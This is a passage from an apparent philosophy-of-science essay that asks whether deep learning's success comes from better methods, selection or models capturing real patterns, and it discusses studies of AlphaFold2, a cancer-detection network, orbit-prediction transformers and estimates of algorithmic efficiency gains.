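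In symbolic AI, programmers wrote explicit rules and could trace every step a program took, but the programs did badly outside narrow settings. Classical statistical learning had good mathematical guarantees, but making its models bigger did not reliably make them better. Deep learning had weaker theory than either, yet it produced the most capable systems. This rough comparison counts against better theory as the main explanation for deep learning's success. It is weaker evidence for better training methods, because Nguyen also credits faster hardware and larger datasets.

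In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho attributes the field's rapid progress to shared data, shared code and open competition. These practices could support both versions of the argument. If a rival laboratory publishes its code and data, an engineer can download them, rerun the experiment and try to improve on the result. The engineer may also discover that the published result was wrong, whereas a physicist who doubts a measurement may have to build an instrument to check it.

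Nguyen agrees that AI research is comparatively easy to reproduce, for much the same reasons, but warns that it is more fragile than it looks. Different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform very differently. Researchers also often change their conclusions about which algorithm is best when they run a wider range of experiments. Sharing code makes it easy to check a reported number, but the general claim researchers draw from it may still be wrong.

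### Better systems and true beliefs

A new optimiser can improve the tomato sorter without giving the engineer more reason to believe that the sorter detects ripeness and not just redness. Better training methods can therefore explain why a system performs well without making people's beliefs about it any less doubtful.

Better methods may reduce the effort people put into understanding. Nguyen observes that improving a system used to require designing a better algorithm, which took expertise and insight. Once engineers could improve systems fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, they had less need for explanations.

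A defender can answer that engineers could hardly keep improving their systems if their beliefs about them were mostly false. An engineer who correctly forecasts a model's loss before training it must know something. But successful results in AI usually come from what Nguyen calls exploratory research, in which researchers start from a working baseline and see what they can discover, rather than confirmatory research, in which they set out to test a prediction. If an engineer tries forty changes, keeps the one that works and then thinks of a reason, the success is weak evidence for the reason. It would be much better evidence if the engineer had predicted which change would work and by how much.

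Even then, the engineer has mostly learned about training, while the grower wants to know what the finished network will do with yellow tomatoes. Nguyen similarly distinguishes capability from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Better benchmark scores might be enough to make systems steadily more capable. But alignment also concerns what systems must not do, and to achieve it, researchers need to know whether a system keeps its intended objectives outside its training conditions. Nguyen thinks good benchmark results are not enough to show this.

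The defender could instead appeal directly to the reliability of methods of inquiry, which philosophers have already debated. Busch (2008), in *No new miracles, same old tricks*, takes from Laudan a distinction between the success of a particular theory and the success of the methods scientists use to pick out approximately true theories. The traditional no-miracles argument starts from successful theories. Psillos offered a newer version, meant to show that the methods are reliable. Busch argues that this version works only if the traditional one does, so the evidence for the newer version is no stronger.

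If this is right, describing how sophisticated AI researchers' methods are isn't enough to establish that they are reliable. Each method needs its own record of correct answers about particular systems. In *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, Elliott (2023) treats historical arguments about science as tests of its methods, and argues that such a test is good only if it concerns a single method. Elliott also thinks a method may be reliable for one type of difficulty and unreliable for another. The success of microscopes in biology therefore doesn't establish that benchmarks are reliable, nor does a good record for benchmarks establish the reliability of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

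### Explaining success by selection

Van Fraassen's selection explanation might make even good methods of inquiry seem unnecessary. On his account, scientists hold successful theories simply because they discarded the others. Engineers may likewise release good networks because they discarded the bad ones, and neither explanation requires anyone to understand why the theories or networks succeed.

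Wray defends the scientific version at length. According to Ruhmkorff, a major part of the defence is that selection can explain why some false theories succeed and why competing theories can both succeed. This fits deep learning well, since two tomato sorters could use quite different features of the photographs and both pass the engineer's test.

But selection still does not explain what makes a particular theory succeed, as Devitt objected. Van der Merwe (2020) has a similar complaint in a review titled *K. Brad Wray*. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know what underlies a process, and van der Merwe finds Wray's account partial at best.

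Wray objects that realists have not shown that the true theory is among those scientists choose from. In another review of *Resisting Scientific Realism*, Rowbottom (2019) replies that Wray has not shown that those theories include an empirically adequate one either, meaning one that is right about everything observable. Similarly, the engineer who chooses the best of 200 networks gets a good one only if training produced a good one. An account of deep learning's success therefore has to explain why modern training methods so often produce good candidates.

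This makes selection less of a rival to the explanatory version of the argument. Engineers choose from the networks that their training methods produce, and they use tests to decide which ones to keep. If the training methods and the tests both improve, the networks that people use will improve too.

Selection is a weaker basis for confidence. Suppose all 200 networks label photographs at random and are right half the time. If the engineer tests them on 100 photographs, the best will typically score about 64%, but it will score only about 50% on new photographs. With 1,000 test photographs, the best will typically score about 54%, because luck raises the top score less on a larger test. In both cases, the engineer can explain the winning score by saying that the other 199 networks scored lower, even though the winner labels at random. To know whether the winner will do well on new photographs,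 the engineer needs to test it on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

### Methods that rest on theories

Richard Boyd, a leading realist, asked why scientific methods lead to theories that make true predictions. According to Devitt, Boyd answered that scientists base their methods on their theories, and that those theories are approximately true. Scientists then use these methods to improve their theories. For example, physicists used a theory of electrons to design the electron microscope and interpret its images, and biologists used the microscope to improve their own theories. If the theory of electrons is roughly right, we should expect the microscope to be reliable.

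On Boyd's account, good methods depend on good theories, which is a problem for anyone who wants to credit methods and not theories. Engineers who found their training methods largely by trial and error can't say that the methods work because they are based on a true theory of networks. Their evidence is that the methods have worked so far, which is useful for judging similar cases but gives little guidance about where the methods will stop working. Nguyen notes that researchers often can't use existing theory to predict when a network will remain reliable. They don't even have a generally dependable way to tell when an input is too different from the training data.

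The best reply is that a method can rest on a theory of something else. When the engineer tests the tomato sorter on 1,000 held-out photographs and it gets 970 right, statistical theory gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

The engineer can therefore be about 95% confident that the sorter's accuracy on such photographs is between roughly 96% and 98%. The calculation requires no knowledge of neural networks and would work equally well for a human picker. Nguyen also notes that many core components of deep learning draw on established mathematics. For example, theorists have proved that gradient-based training converges in simple settings, which gave engineers a reason to try it in complicated ones.

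So some of the field's reliability can come from other theories, but only where those theories apply. The margin of error is valid only if the test photographs are a random sample of the ones the grower cares about. It doesn't apply to yellow tomatoes under electric lamps. For those, the engineer needs to test again or know what the network responds to.

Realists also have to be careful how much reliability they claim. In *A Methodological Argument Against Scientific Realism*, Rowbottom supposes that scientific methods produce approximately true theories 80% of the time. A new theory might contradict four earlier ones so strongly that it can be approximately true only if none of them was. If each success or failure is independent of the others, the chance that the methods failed all four times is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Scientists who believed their methods were this reliable would have to treat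 the new theory as very improbable.

Good evidence for the new theory might not be enough to justify confidence in it. Rowbottom imagines scientists who are 90% confident in the new theory because it is accurate and simple, and 10% confident in the latest of the four old theories, which roughly agree with one another. Once the scientists take into account that their reliable methods selected all four old theories, their confidence in the new one falls to about 3%. Rowbottom thinks this result is clearly wrong and takes it as a reason to doubt that the methods are so reliable.

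This argument is weaker against Devitt's position because he thinks older methods were worse. If the methods behind the four old theories were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% reliable, the chance that all of them failed is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 1 in 26, which is still low, but a strong new theory could overcome it. Similarly, a researcher who thinks tests of AI systems have greatly improved can accept a new result that contradicts several old ones much more easily than one who thinks the tests were always reliable.

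### Methods nobody has thought of yet

Wray agrees with Devitt that technological developments have made present theories more successful than past ones. His main argument against Devitt is that scientists will probably keep inventing new methods, and some of these will produce data that current theories can't accommodate. Wray calls this the argument from unconceived methods.

Park describes several of Wray's examples. When astronomers adopted the earth-centred system in the second century, nobody had conceived of a telescope. In the seventeenth century, Galileo used one to observe the phases of Venus, which refuted the system. Nineteenth-century anthropologists thought Neanderthal remains came from diseased modern humans. In the early twenty-first century, DNA sequencing showed that Europeans and Asians had inherited some genes from Neanderthals. Max Planck applied probability theory to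 the light given off by hot bodies, and his work led physicists from classical to quantum mechanics.

A new method doesn't always require new technology. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* gives the example of blind experiments, in which people don't know which treatment they are getting. These were possible for centuries before the first on record, in the late eighteenth century, when Louis XVI appointed commissioners to investigate a supposed healing force called animal magnetism. Similarly, any deep learning researcher with a standard network and dataset could have shuffled the labels to run the random-label experiment.

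A new idea can weaken a conclusion without a new experiment. Rowbottom explains that the support a piece of evidence gives a hypothesis depends on how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. That likelihood depends on the alternatives, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the engineer assumes that the network either detects ripeness or guesses, and thinks the two equally likely. A guesser would almost never score 97%, so after the test the engineer is nearly certain that the network detects ripeness. Then a colleague suggests that it may detect only redness, which would give the same score on a red variety. If the engineer had started with all three possibilities as equally likely, the test would have left ripeness and redness at about 50% each.

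The philosopher Kyle Stanford based a general argument against scientific realism on past scientists' failure to think of alternatives to their theories. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls this the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it.

Park offers two replies to Wray. First, Wray predicts that only some present theories will be overthrown, and realists claim only that most of them are approximately true, so both could be right. Second, new methods often strengthen existing theories. Atomic clocks on fast jets, particle accelerators and satellite navigation all supported special relativity, though nobody had conceived of them when Einstein proposed it in 1905. Park also concludes that infinitely many future methods will support the theory, which three examples cannot show. But Park's underlying advice to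 judge each theory on its own record is sensible. The claim that the sorter detects ripeness deserves more confidence if it has survived tests with a painted tomato, a yellow variety and a new camera than if it rests on a thousand similar photographs.

Applying Park's advice to AI raises a difficulty that physicists don't have. Electrons have not changed since 1905, so a test that supported special relativity decades ago still counts. But AI researchers keep building new systems, and Nguyen points out that each generation brings new abilities and new ways of failing, so what needs explaining keeps changing. If an engineer has been right about tomato sorters for ten years, that is only modest evidence that the engineer will be right about a new system that also plans the harvest and negotiates with buyers. Methods of inquiry could improve every year while claims about the newest systems became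 less reliable, if the systems became harder to understand faster than the methods improved. Nguyen thinks something similar has happened with methods for controlling how models behave, which have not kept pace with what the models can do.

### What the argument predicts

If better methods of inquiry justify more confidence, claims about AI systems should hold up more often now than they used to. This is the counterpart of Devitt's rising success ratio. In principle, people can check it by comparing older and newer claims of similar difficulty, since "this model scores 90% on this test" is easier to get right than "this model will never help anyone build a weapon". They would also have to allow the same amount of time for problems to emerge, because a claim made last month has had little chance to fail.

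Counting the claims that critics have overturned could be misleading, because better methods also make mistakes easier to find. Suppose researchers once made 100 claims, of which 40 were false, and critics could detect only a quarter of the false ones, so they overturned 10. Later, researchers make another 100 claims, of which only 20 are false, but critics can now detect three-quarters of the false ones, so they overturn 15. The record looks worse although the claims have become more reliable. A fairer check would apply the newer tests to both sets, if the older systems still exist to test. Critics would then overturn about 30 of the old claims and 15 of the new ones.

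If claims about AI systems proved correct no more often than before, better training methods could still explain why the systems have improved. But the grower would have no more reason than before to believe what the engineer says about next spring's tomatoes.

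## The argument that models succeed because they capture real patterns

The best of the engineer's 200 tomato sorters may outperform the rest because its calculations track a real pattern, some regular difference between ripe and unripe tomatoes. In 2024, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel turned this idea into a no-miracles argument for AI. They argued that a scientific AI model that makes many correct predictions probably represents its subject accurately, at least if the standard no-miracles argument works.

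### From true theories to accurate models

Realists call successful theories approximately true, but "true" is an odd word for a trained network, which consists of numbers and contains no statements. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel instead use "accurate", which can also describe things that aren't statements, such as maps.

The argument is about probabilities, and Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, set it out in roughly this form before criticising it:

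1. P(S | C and F) is high.
2. P(S | not C and F) is low.
3. Therefore, P(C | S and F) is high.

P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y. The argument concerns any one model from the group of predictive AI models that scientists use. S means that the model is empirically successful. C means that it captures its target, which in the 2024 version means accurately representing the things its task is about. F is background evidence about the share of models in the group that have turned out to be successful.

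The main example in 2024 was AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At CASP14, a contest that compares predicted shapes with measured ones, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom. The runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold2 makes an initial prediction of the shape and then refines it. Such accuracy would be very surprising if the program kept breaking the rules of geometry, for example by placing two atoms right next to a third but far from each other.

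The argument is about the finished program, not how DeepMind made it. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel point out that AlphaFold2 would predict just as well if it had appeared on a computer by accident, without any training.

### Why the base rate matters

Without F, the argument would be invalid. Suppose that a model that captures its target has a 95% chance of success, and a model that doesn't has a 5% chance. Both premises then look good. But suppose only 1% of models capture their targets. Out of 10,000 models, 100 capture their targets, and 95 of those succeed. Of the other 9,900, 495 succeed. A successful model therefore has a 95 in 590 chance of having captured its target, or about 16%. If half of all models captured their targets, the same calculation would give 95%.

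The share of models that capture their targets is the base rate, and nobody can observe it directly. People can observe how often models succeed, though, and this is why F is in the argument. If *f* is the share that succeed and *c* is the base rate, then

*f* = 0.95*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*), so *c* = (*f* − 0.05) / 0.90

If 32% of models succeed, 30% of all models have captured their targets, and a successful model has an 89% chance of having done so. So the argument can work even when most models fail.

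This repair uses the two premises to estimate the base rate, which makes the result very sensitive to premise 2. Suppose 32% of all models succeed. If models that miss their targets succeed 30% of the time instead of 5%, the estimated base rate is only about 3%, and a successful model's chance of having captured its target falls from 89% to 9%. The estimate also depends on which models people count. If engineers discard their failures without reporting them, the success rate *f* will look higher than it is.

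Premise 2 is open to doubt. The philosopher Sullivan notes that machine learning models may rely on relationships far removed from the systems they are about, such as loose correlations instead of causes. One example would be a tomato sorter that detects redness.

### A weaker conclusion

A different objection is that a network can't represent anything, because representation requires someone who means one thing to stand for another. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) answered that many philosophers and psychologists explain how brains represent things without appealing to anyone's intentions, and that the same explanations could cover networks. The argument therefore depends on a disputed theory of the mind. Duede points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) that AI researchers often use "representation" simply for a pattern of activity in a network,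 so their use of the word does little to settle the dispute.

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) now draw the weaker conclusion that success supports the existence of quasi-representations, which are things that would count as representations if they were about something. Suppose spilled coffee dries in the exact shape of a town's streets. The stain isn't about the town, but a visitor could use it to find the station because its lines match the streets. Similarly, a network's internal numbers could match the weather or a protein closely enough to produce good predictions, whether or not they are about it.

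The weaker conclusion makes the argument more plausible. Even people who reject scientific realism can accept it, because they can understand quasi-representation in a thin way. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel also claim only that their argument is as strong as no-miracles reasoning is elsewhere. Someone who thinks the standard no-miracles argument is bad can accept that comparison and reject both arguments.

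Such a weak conclusion risks being trivial. If any internal state that leads to correct answers counts as a quasi-representation, saying that a successful model has one adds nothing to saying that it is successful. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this objection. The claim has more content if researchers can check it by some means other than counting correct answers.

Their example, the weather model GraphCast, is one where researchers have started to do so. GraphCast, also from DeepMind, learned to forecast from past weather data. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) report that models of this kind match and sometimes beat traditional models, which solve the equations of physics. They found internal features that correspond to tropical cyclones, and when they strengthened one of these features, GraphCast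 forecast a stronger storm.

Comparisons between models also provide some evidence. In preliminary results for a workshop at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Craig measured how closely GraphCast and another weather model, Aurora, match in which situations they treat as similar. The score was about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the middle latitudes in winter, whereas comparisons between language models and vision models typically give 0.06 to 0.22. This agreement would be expected if both models had captured the same features of the atmosphere, but models that learn from similar weather records could also pick up the same quirks in those records.

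### Whether models really predict

Realists who demand novel predictions could count the tomato sorter's answers on the held-out photographs as novel under the weaker standard. Pizzochero and Ratti think this is too generous.

The argument starts from a distinction between prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a known fact if it was built to fit that fact, and predicts a fact if it implies it without having been built to fit it. Einstein's general relativity implied that the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers were impressed when they observed the effect. They would have been much less impressed if Einstein had adjusted the theory to fit it.

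Pizzochero and Ratti call a network's correct answer to an input an accommodation if training selected the network to give that answer for that input, and a prediction otherwise. They argue that even a correct answer on a new photograph may be an accommodation, because training selects a network for the patterns in its training data, and the new photograph may contain the same patterns.

The patterns in this argument are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the dots form five evenly spaced bars, you can describe the picture much more briefly by giving the number and size of the bars.

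Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate the point with a network that detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it from scratch on up to 32,000 small tissue images, labelled by pathologists as cancerous or not, from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on held-out slides from the same hospital and on all 34,904 images from a second hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently.

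The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

On their account, a correct answer at the first hospital is an accommodation even if the image is new, because the image contains only patterns that training selected for. These patterns include the signs of cancer and the effects of that hospital's stain. An image from the second hospital shares the signs of cancer but has a different stain, so a correct answer there is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction. A pure prediction would require an image that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could classify such an image correctly only by luck.

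### Measuring how far an answer is a prediction

Nobody can count the patterns in an image, so Pizzochero and Ratti use distance as a substitute. Just before its final step, the network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. They treat this list as an arrow and scale it to length 1. The prediction score of a new image is the average distance from the tip of its arrow to the tips of the *k* nearest training arrows, divided by √2:

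*S* = (1/√2) × (1/*k*) × Σ ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*ⱼ)‖

(This *S* is a score, not the S for success above.) *z*(*x*) is the new image's arrow, the *z*(*x*ⱼ) are the arrows of its *k* nearest training images, and the bars mean distance. Since none of the 512 numbers is negative, two arrows are never more than a right angle apart, so their tips are never more than √2 apart. The score therefore runs from 0, for an image the network represents exactly like its nearest training images, to 1, for one it represents as completely unlike all of them.

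If each image were represented by two numbers instead of 512, a new image might be at (0.8, 0.6) and its two nearest training images at (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The distances from the new image are about 0.28 and 0.63, which average about 0.46. Dividing by √2 gives a score of about 0.32.

Most scores for the second hospital were much lower than that. With *k* = 10, correctly classified images had a median score of 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36, while incorrectly classified images had a median of 0.19. Among the correctly classified images, the network's confidence tended to fall as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (−1 would mean it always fell). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of the network's successes are closer to accommodations, and that it tends to fail where it would have to predict.

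They found similarly low scores for ESM-2, a Meta model with 650 million weights, trained on tens of millions of protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. Its training set was too large to process, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. For the 5,583 amino acids it got right, the median score was 0.17 with *k* = 10. Using the full training set could only have lowered the scores. They add that most new database entries are relatives of old ones, so a protein added after the model was trained may still resemble its training data.

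The prediction score's weakness is that it measures distance as the network represents it. If the network has learned to ignore the stain, it will put images from the two hospitals close together, and their scores will be low. This seems to have happened, since with *k* = 1,000 the median for correct answers was 0.18 on held-out images from the first hospital and 0.19 at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as more evidence of accommodation, but the medians would also be similar if the network had captured only the signs of cancer. The score's link with confidence is also partly built in, because the network's final step uses the same 512 numbers. An image that falls in the gap between the cancerous and healthy groups will therefore usually get a probability near one half.

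The protein scores are harder to interpret because Pizzochero and Ratti represent each protein by an average over all its amino acids. Every hidden amino acid in a protein therefore gets the same score, however hard it was to guess.

They also consider whether their standard would make predictions rare in all of science, since Einstein also had data about gravity before anyone saw starlight bend. They answer that Einstein also relied on principles that didn't come from the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. This answer is fair for the cancer network but less so for AlphaFold2, whose designers built in geometrical constraints and the knowledge that proteins with a common ancestor tend to fold alike. By the same reasoning, some of AlphaFold2's successes should count as more like predictions.

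### A dilemma for the no-miracles argument

Pizzochero and Ratti use these results to pose a dilemma. If "success" means making novel predictions in the strict sense, AI models almost never succeed, so premise 1 is false. If it means getting new inputs right, success is too easy, because a network that relied on the first hospital's stain would also do well on new images from that hospital.

The defender could count only success under a distribution shift, such as the move to the second hospital. But Pizzochero and Ratti argue that these successes are still mostly accommodations and can be explained by how training selected the model. If so, they would be no miracle even if the model had not captured its target.

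The defender's best reply is that training doesn't fully explain the network's success. Training selected the network for doing well on images from the first hospital, but it could also have selected a network that recognised cancer only under that hospital's stain. To explain why the actual network also works at the second hospital, we have to add that the patterns it learned are present there too. Pizzochero and Ratti give this explanation themselves, and it is very close to what the no-miracles argument was meant to show.

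Suppose a researcher thinks the network is equally likely to have captured general signs of cancer or signs that appear only under the first hospital's stain. Good results at the first hospital leave the odds at 50:50, because both kinds of network are equally likely to do well there. At the second hospital, a network that captured general signs might have a 90% chance of doing well, and one that captured stain-specific signs a 10% chance. Good results there raise the probability that the network has captured general signs to 90%. The calculation is the same whether one calls the correct answers predictions or accommodations.

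Philosophers who value prediction can accept this too. The dilemma is a serious problem for those who think that predicting a fact is always better evidence than accommodating it. Others value prediction only as a sign of something else, such as that a theory has captured a real regularity. They can treat success under a shift as the same kind of sign, and Pizzochero and Ratti agree that it should raise confidence that a model has captured the patterns of interest. So the two sides disagree less about the cancer network than about whether to call the inference a no-miracles argument.

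The reply limits the argument, because high accuracy on ordinary held-out data is no longer enough to show that a model captured a real pattern. The defender also needs to test each model under changed conditions. Even then, passing is evidence only that the model captured something common to both sets of conditions. If the two hospitals used the same make of scanner, for example, the network could rely on features specific to that scanner's images and still pass.

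### How training methods decide which patterns a model captures

A model succeeds because it captures real patterns, and engineers now have more successful models because training methods have improved. Both explanations can be true, because training may work by selecting models that capture patterns. A better method may produce a model that captures more patterns, or different ones.

Two studies of planetary orbits show how much the method can matter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best matched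 its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong, and some didn't include the distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had learned enough about the game for the task they were trained on, but less than a player would know.

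Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to the training method. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. In a simplified version of the problem, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this.

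They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. With only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's laws require over a short time step, the network encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. So one setting, chosen by the engineer, largely determined which of two real patterns the network captured.

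The Kepler-like network also predicted better, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. An engineer who kept the network with the lowest error would therefore have discarded the one that worked more like Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

The no-miracles argument cannot settle such cases because it applies equally to both networks. Both succeed, and both have captured something real. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) similarly argues that deep learning systems in general often track real regularities but unify them only weakly. Physicists use one law for planets, tides and falling apples, while a network may have a separate rule for each.

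### Prediction without explanation

Realists usually want to know what the world is like, and a model can make good predictions without anyone learning this from it. An argument that successful models capture something real might therefore appeal to realists without giving them the knowledge they want. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call the outputs of such models "naked predictions", meaning numbers that come with no account of what exists or how it works. If scientists can get all the predictions they need this way, it is hard to say why science needs theories about unobservable things.

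They consider several reasons for wanting theories anyway, and find most of them inconclusive. A theory of gravity also applies to a new solar system, for instance, but a powerful enough learning algorithm could learn to predict that system too. They suspect that algorithms may struggle with systems whose behaviour changes abruptly after a tiny disturbance, though they don't regard this as settled. The defence of realism they find most compelling is that people value, for its own sake, an understanding of what the world is made of.

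A model can capture a real pattern without helping people understand it. Hooker and Hooker imagine that Newton had failed to find the law of gravity but had a machine learning program whose internal states he could examine. They think he would probably have found hundreds of pages of numerical relationships and no inverse-square law. The program could use this description, but Newton could not. They also imagine a Martian who finds those pages perfectly clear, and ask whether "understandable" means anything more than convenient for human minds.

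The orbit experiments come close to running this thought experiment, and the results are a little more encouraging than Hooker and Hooker expected. Liu and colleagues found a simple trace of force in their two-position network, but they did so by checking whether the network's internal numbers matched the force, which they already knew from Newton. In a field that has no such theory yet, researchers would first have to work out which quantities to look for.

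## How much of recent progress comes from better training methods

Training choices affect which patterns a network captures, so better choices should produce better networks. But next year's tomato sorter may also beat this year's because the engineer collected more photographs or rented more computers. The computing used for the largest models grew enormously over the same years that training methods improved. To tell how much of the progress came from better methods, researchers have to estimate what the extra computing and data would have achieved with the old methods.

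### Compute saved at a fixed score

The usual measure of progress in training methods is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. Compute here means the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training.

Suppose the engineer wants to know how much a new optimiser helps. The engineer picks a target, say 97% accuracy on held-out photographs, and trains sorters of several sizes with the old optimiser. Plotting each sorter's score against its compute gives a curve, which reaches 97% at 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Repeating this with the new optimiser gives a curve that reaches 97% at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The ratio of the two compute figures, 4, is the compute-equivalent gain.

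Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of this kind in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019 (recounted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). That is a halving about every 15 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) relies on published results because retraining hundreds of old models would cost too much. It fits a scaling law to those results, with extra terms that allow the same resources to produce better performance in later years. It estimates that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute that developers used rose about ten-million-fold. Because these factors multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, which are about 4.3 and 7. By that measure,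 methods supplied a little under two-fifths of the progress. The paper likewise concludes that compute contributed more than methods.

Other estimates looked similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures for how long the required compute takes to halve: eight months, six months and seven and a half months. The last is based on the falling price of reaching a given score. The researchers behind it tried to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and found that efficiency rose about threefold a year.

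Estimates from historical records treat progress in methods as whatever the other causes leave unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital do not account for. The usual formula is

*C* = *A* × *T*

where *C* is an index of capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *C* rises 1,000-fold while *T* rises 100-fold, then *A* must have risen tenfold.

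This kind of leftover includes anything the researchers failed to measure, such as cleaner data. It is also hard to estimate because later models were usually bigger too, and the effects of two causes that rise together are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimate of 22,000 about tenfold. Another weakness of the formula is its assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

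### Savings that grow with scale

To test that assumption, Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and retrained it with one component changed at a time, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and how the network encodes word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two, and the choice between common schedules made almost no difference.

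They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time while updating a memory. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern recipe would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When they combined the changes, it was 7.9 times as efficient, presumably because some of the improvements fix the same problem and their savings overlap.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the researchers took rough figures from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76×. The estimate of 22,000× is about 290 times larger.

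They attribute most of the gap to having measured the savings on small models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar sizes, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens when two architectures have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose that the LSTM's loss, above the floor that no model can get below, falls in proportion to compute^−0.07, and the transformer's in proportion to compute^−0.10. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's saving grows in proportion to

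compute^(1 − 0.07/0.10) = compute^0.3

where "compute" is the amount the LSTM uses. Each tenfold increase then doubles the saving, since 10^0.3 is about 2. A transformer that saves 8× in a laboratory test would save 64× at a thousand times the compute.

By contrast, the smaller improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. Gundlach and colleagues found this by also training a "retro" transformer, which reversed four changes made since 2017. Its scaling exponent was nearly the same as the modern transformer's.

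They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for training budgets in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data by a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes by a factor of 2.6. Together, these reduced it by a factor of about 3,360. On a log scale, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total reduction, and the first two changes together account for 88%.

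These numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The curves come from networks with at most 29 million weights, and a small error in an exponent grows over a long extrapolation. In the example above, six tenfold increases in compute multiply the saving by about 63. If the ratio of the exponents were 0.75 instead of 0.70, those increases would multiply it by only 32. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, the same two changes still accounted for most of the total.

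Ho and colleagues considered changing exponents but left them out of their main model because their data suggested that the effect was small. One version that let the exponents change predicted results about as well as a model that assumed no progress in methods. Their evidence covers models at realistic scales, but those models differed in many ways at once. The controlled experiments give better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, and other researchers have found the same in speech models. Nobody has trained a large LSTM to check how far the advantage grows.

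### Why the shares do not add up

If a method's benefit depends on scale, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the two. Suppose a new method differs from an old one only in efficiency, and is 2× as efficient at 1 unit of compute and 10× as efficient at 100 units. A company that used to train its models with the old method and 1 unit now uses the new method and 100 units.

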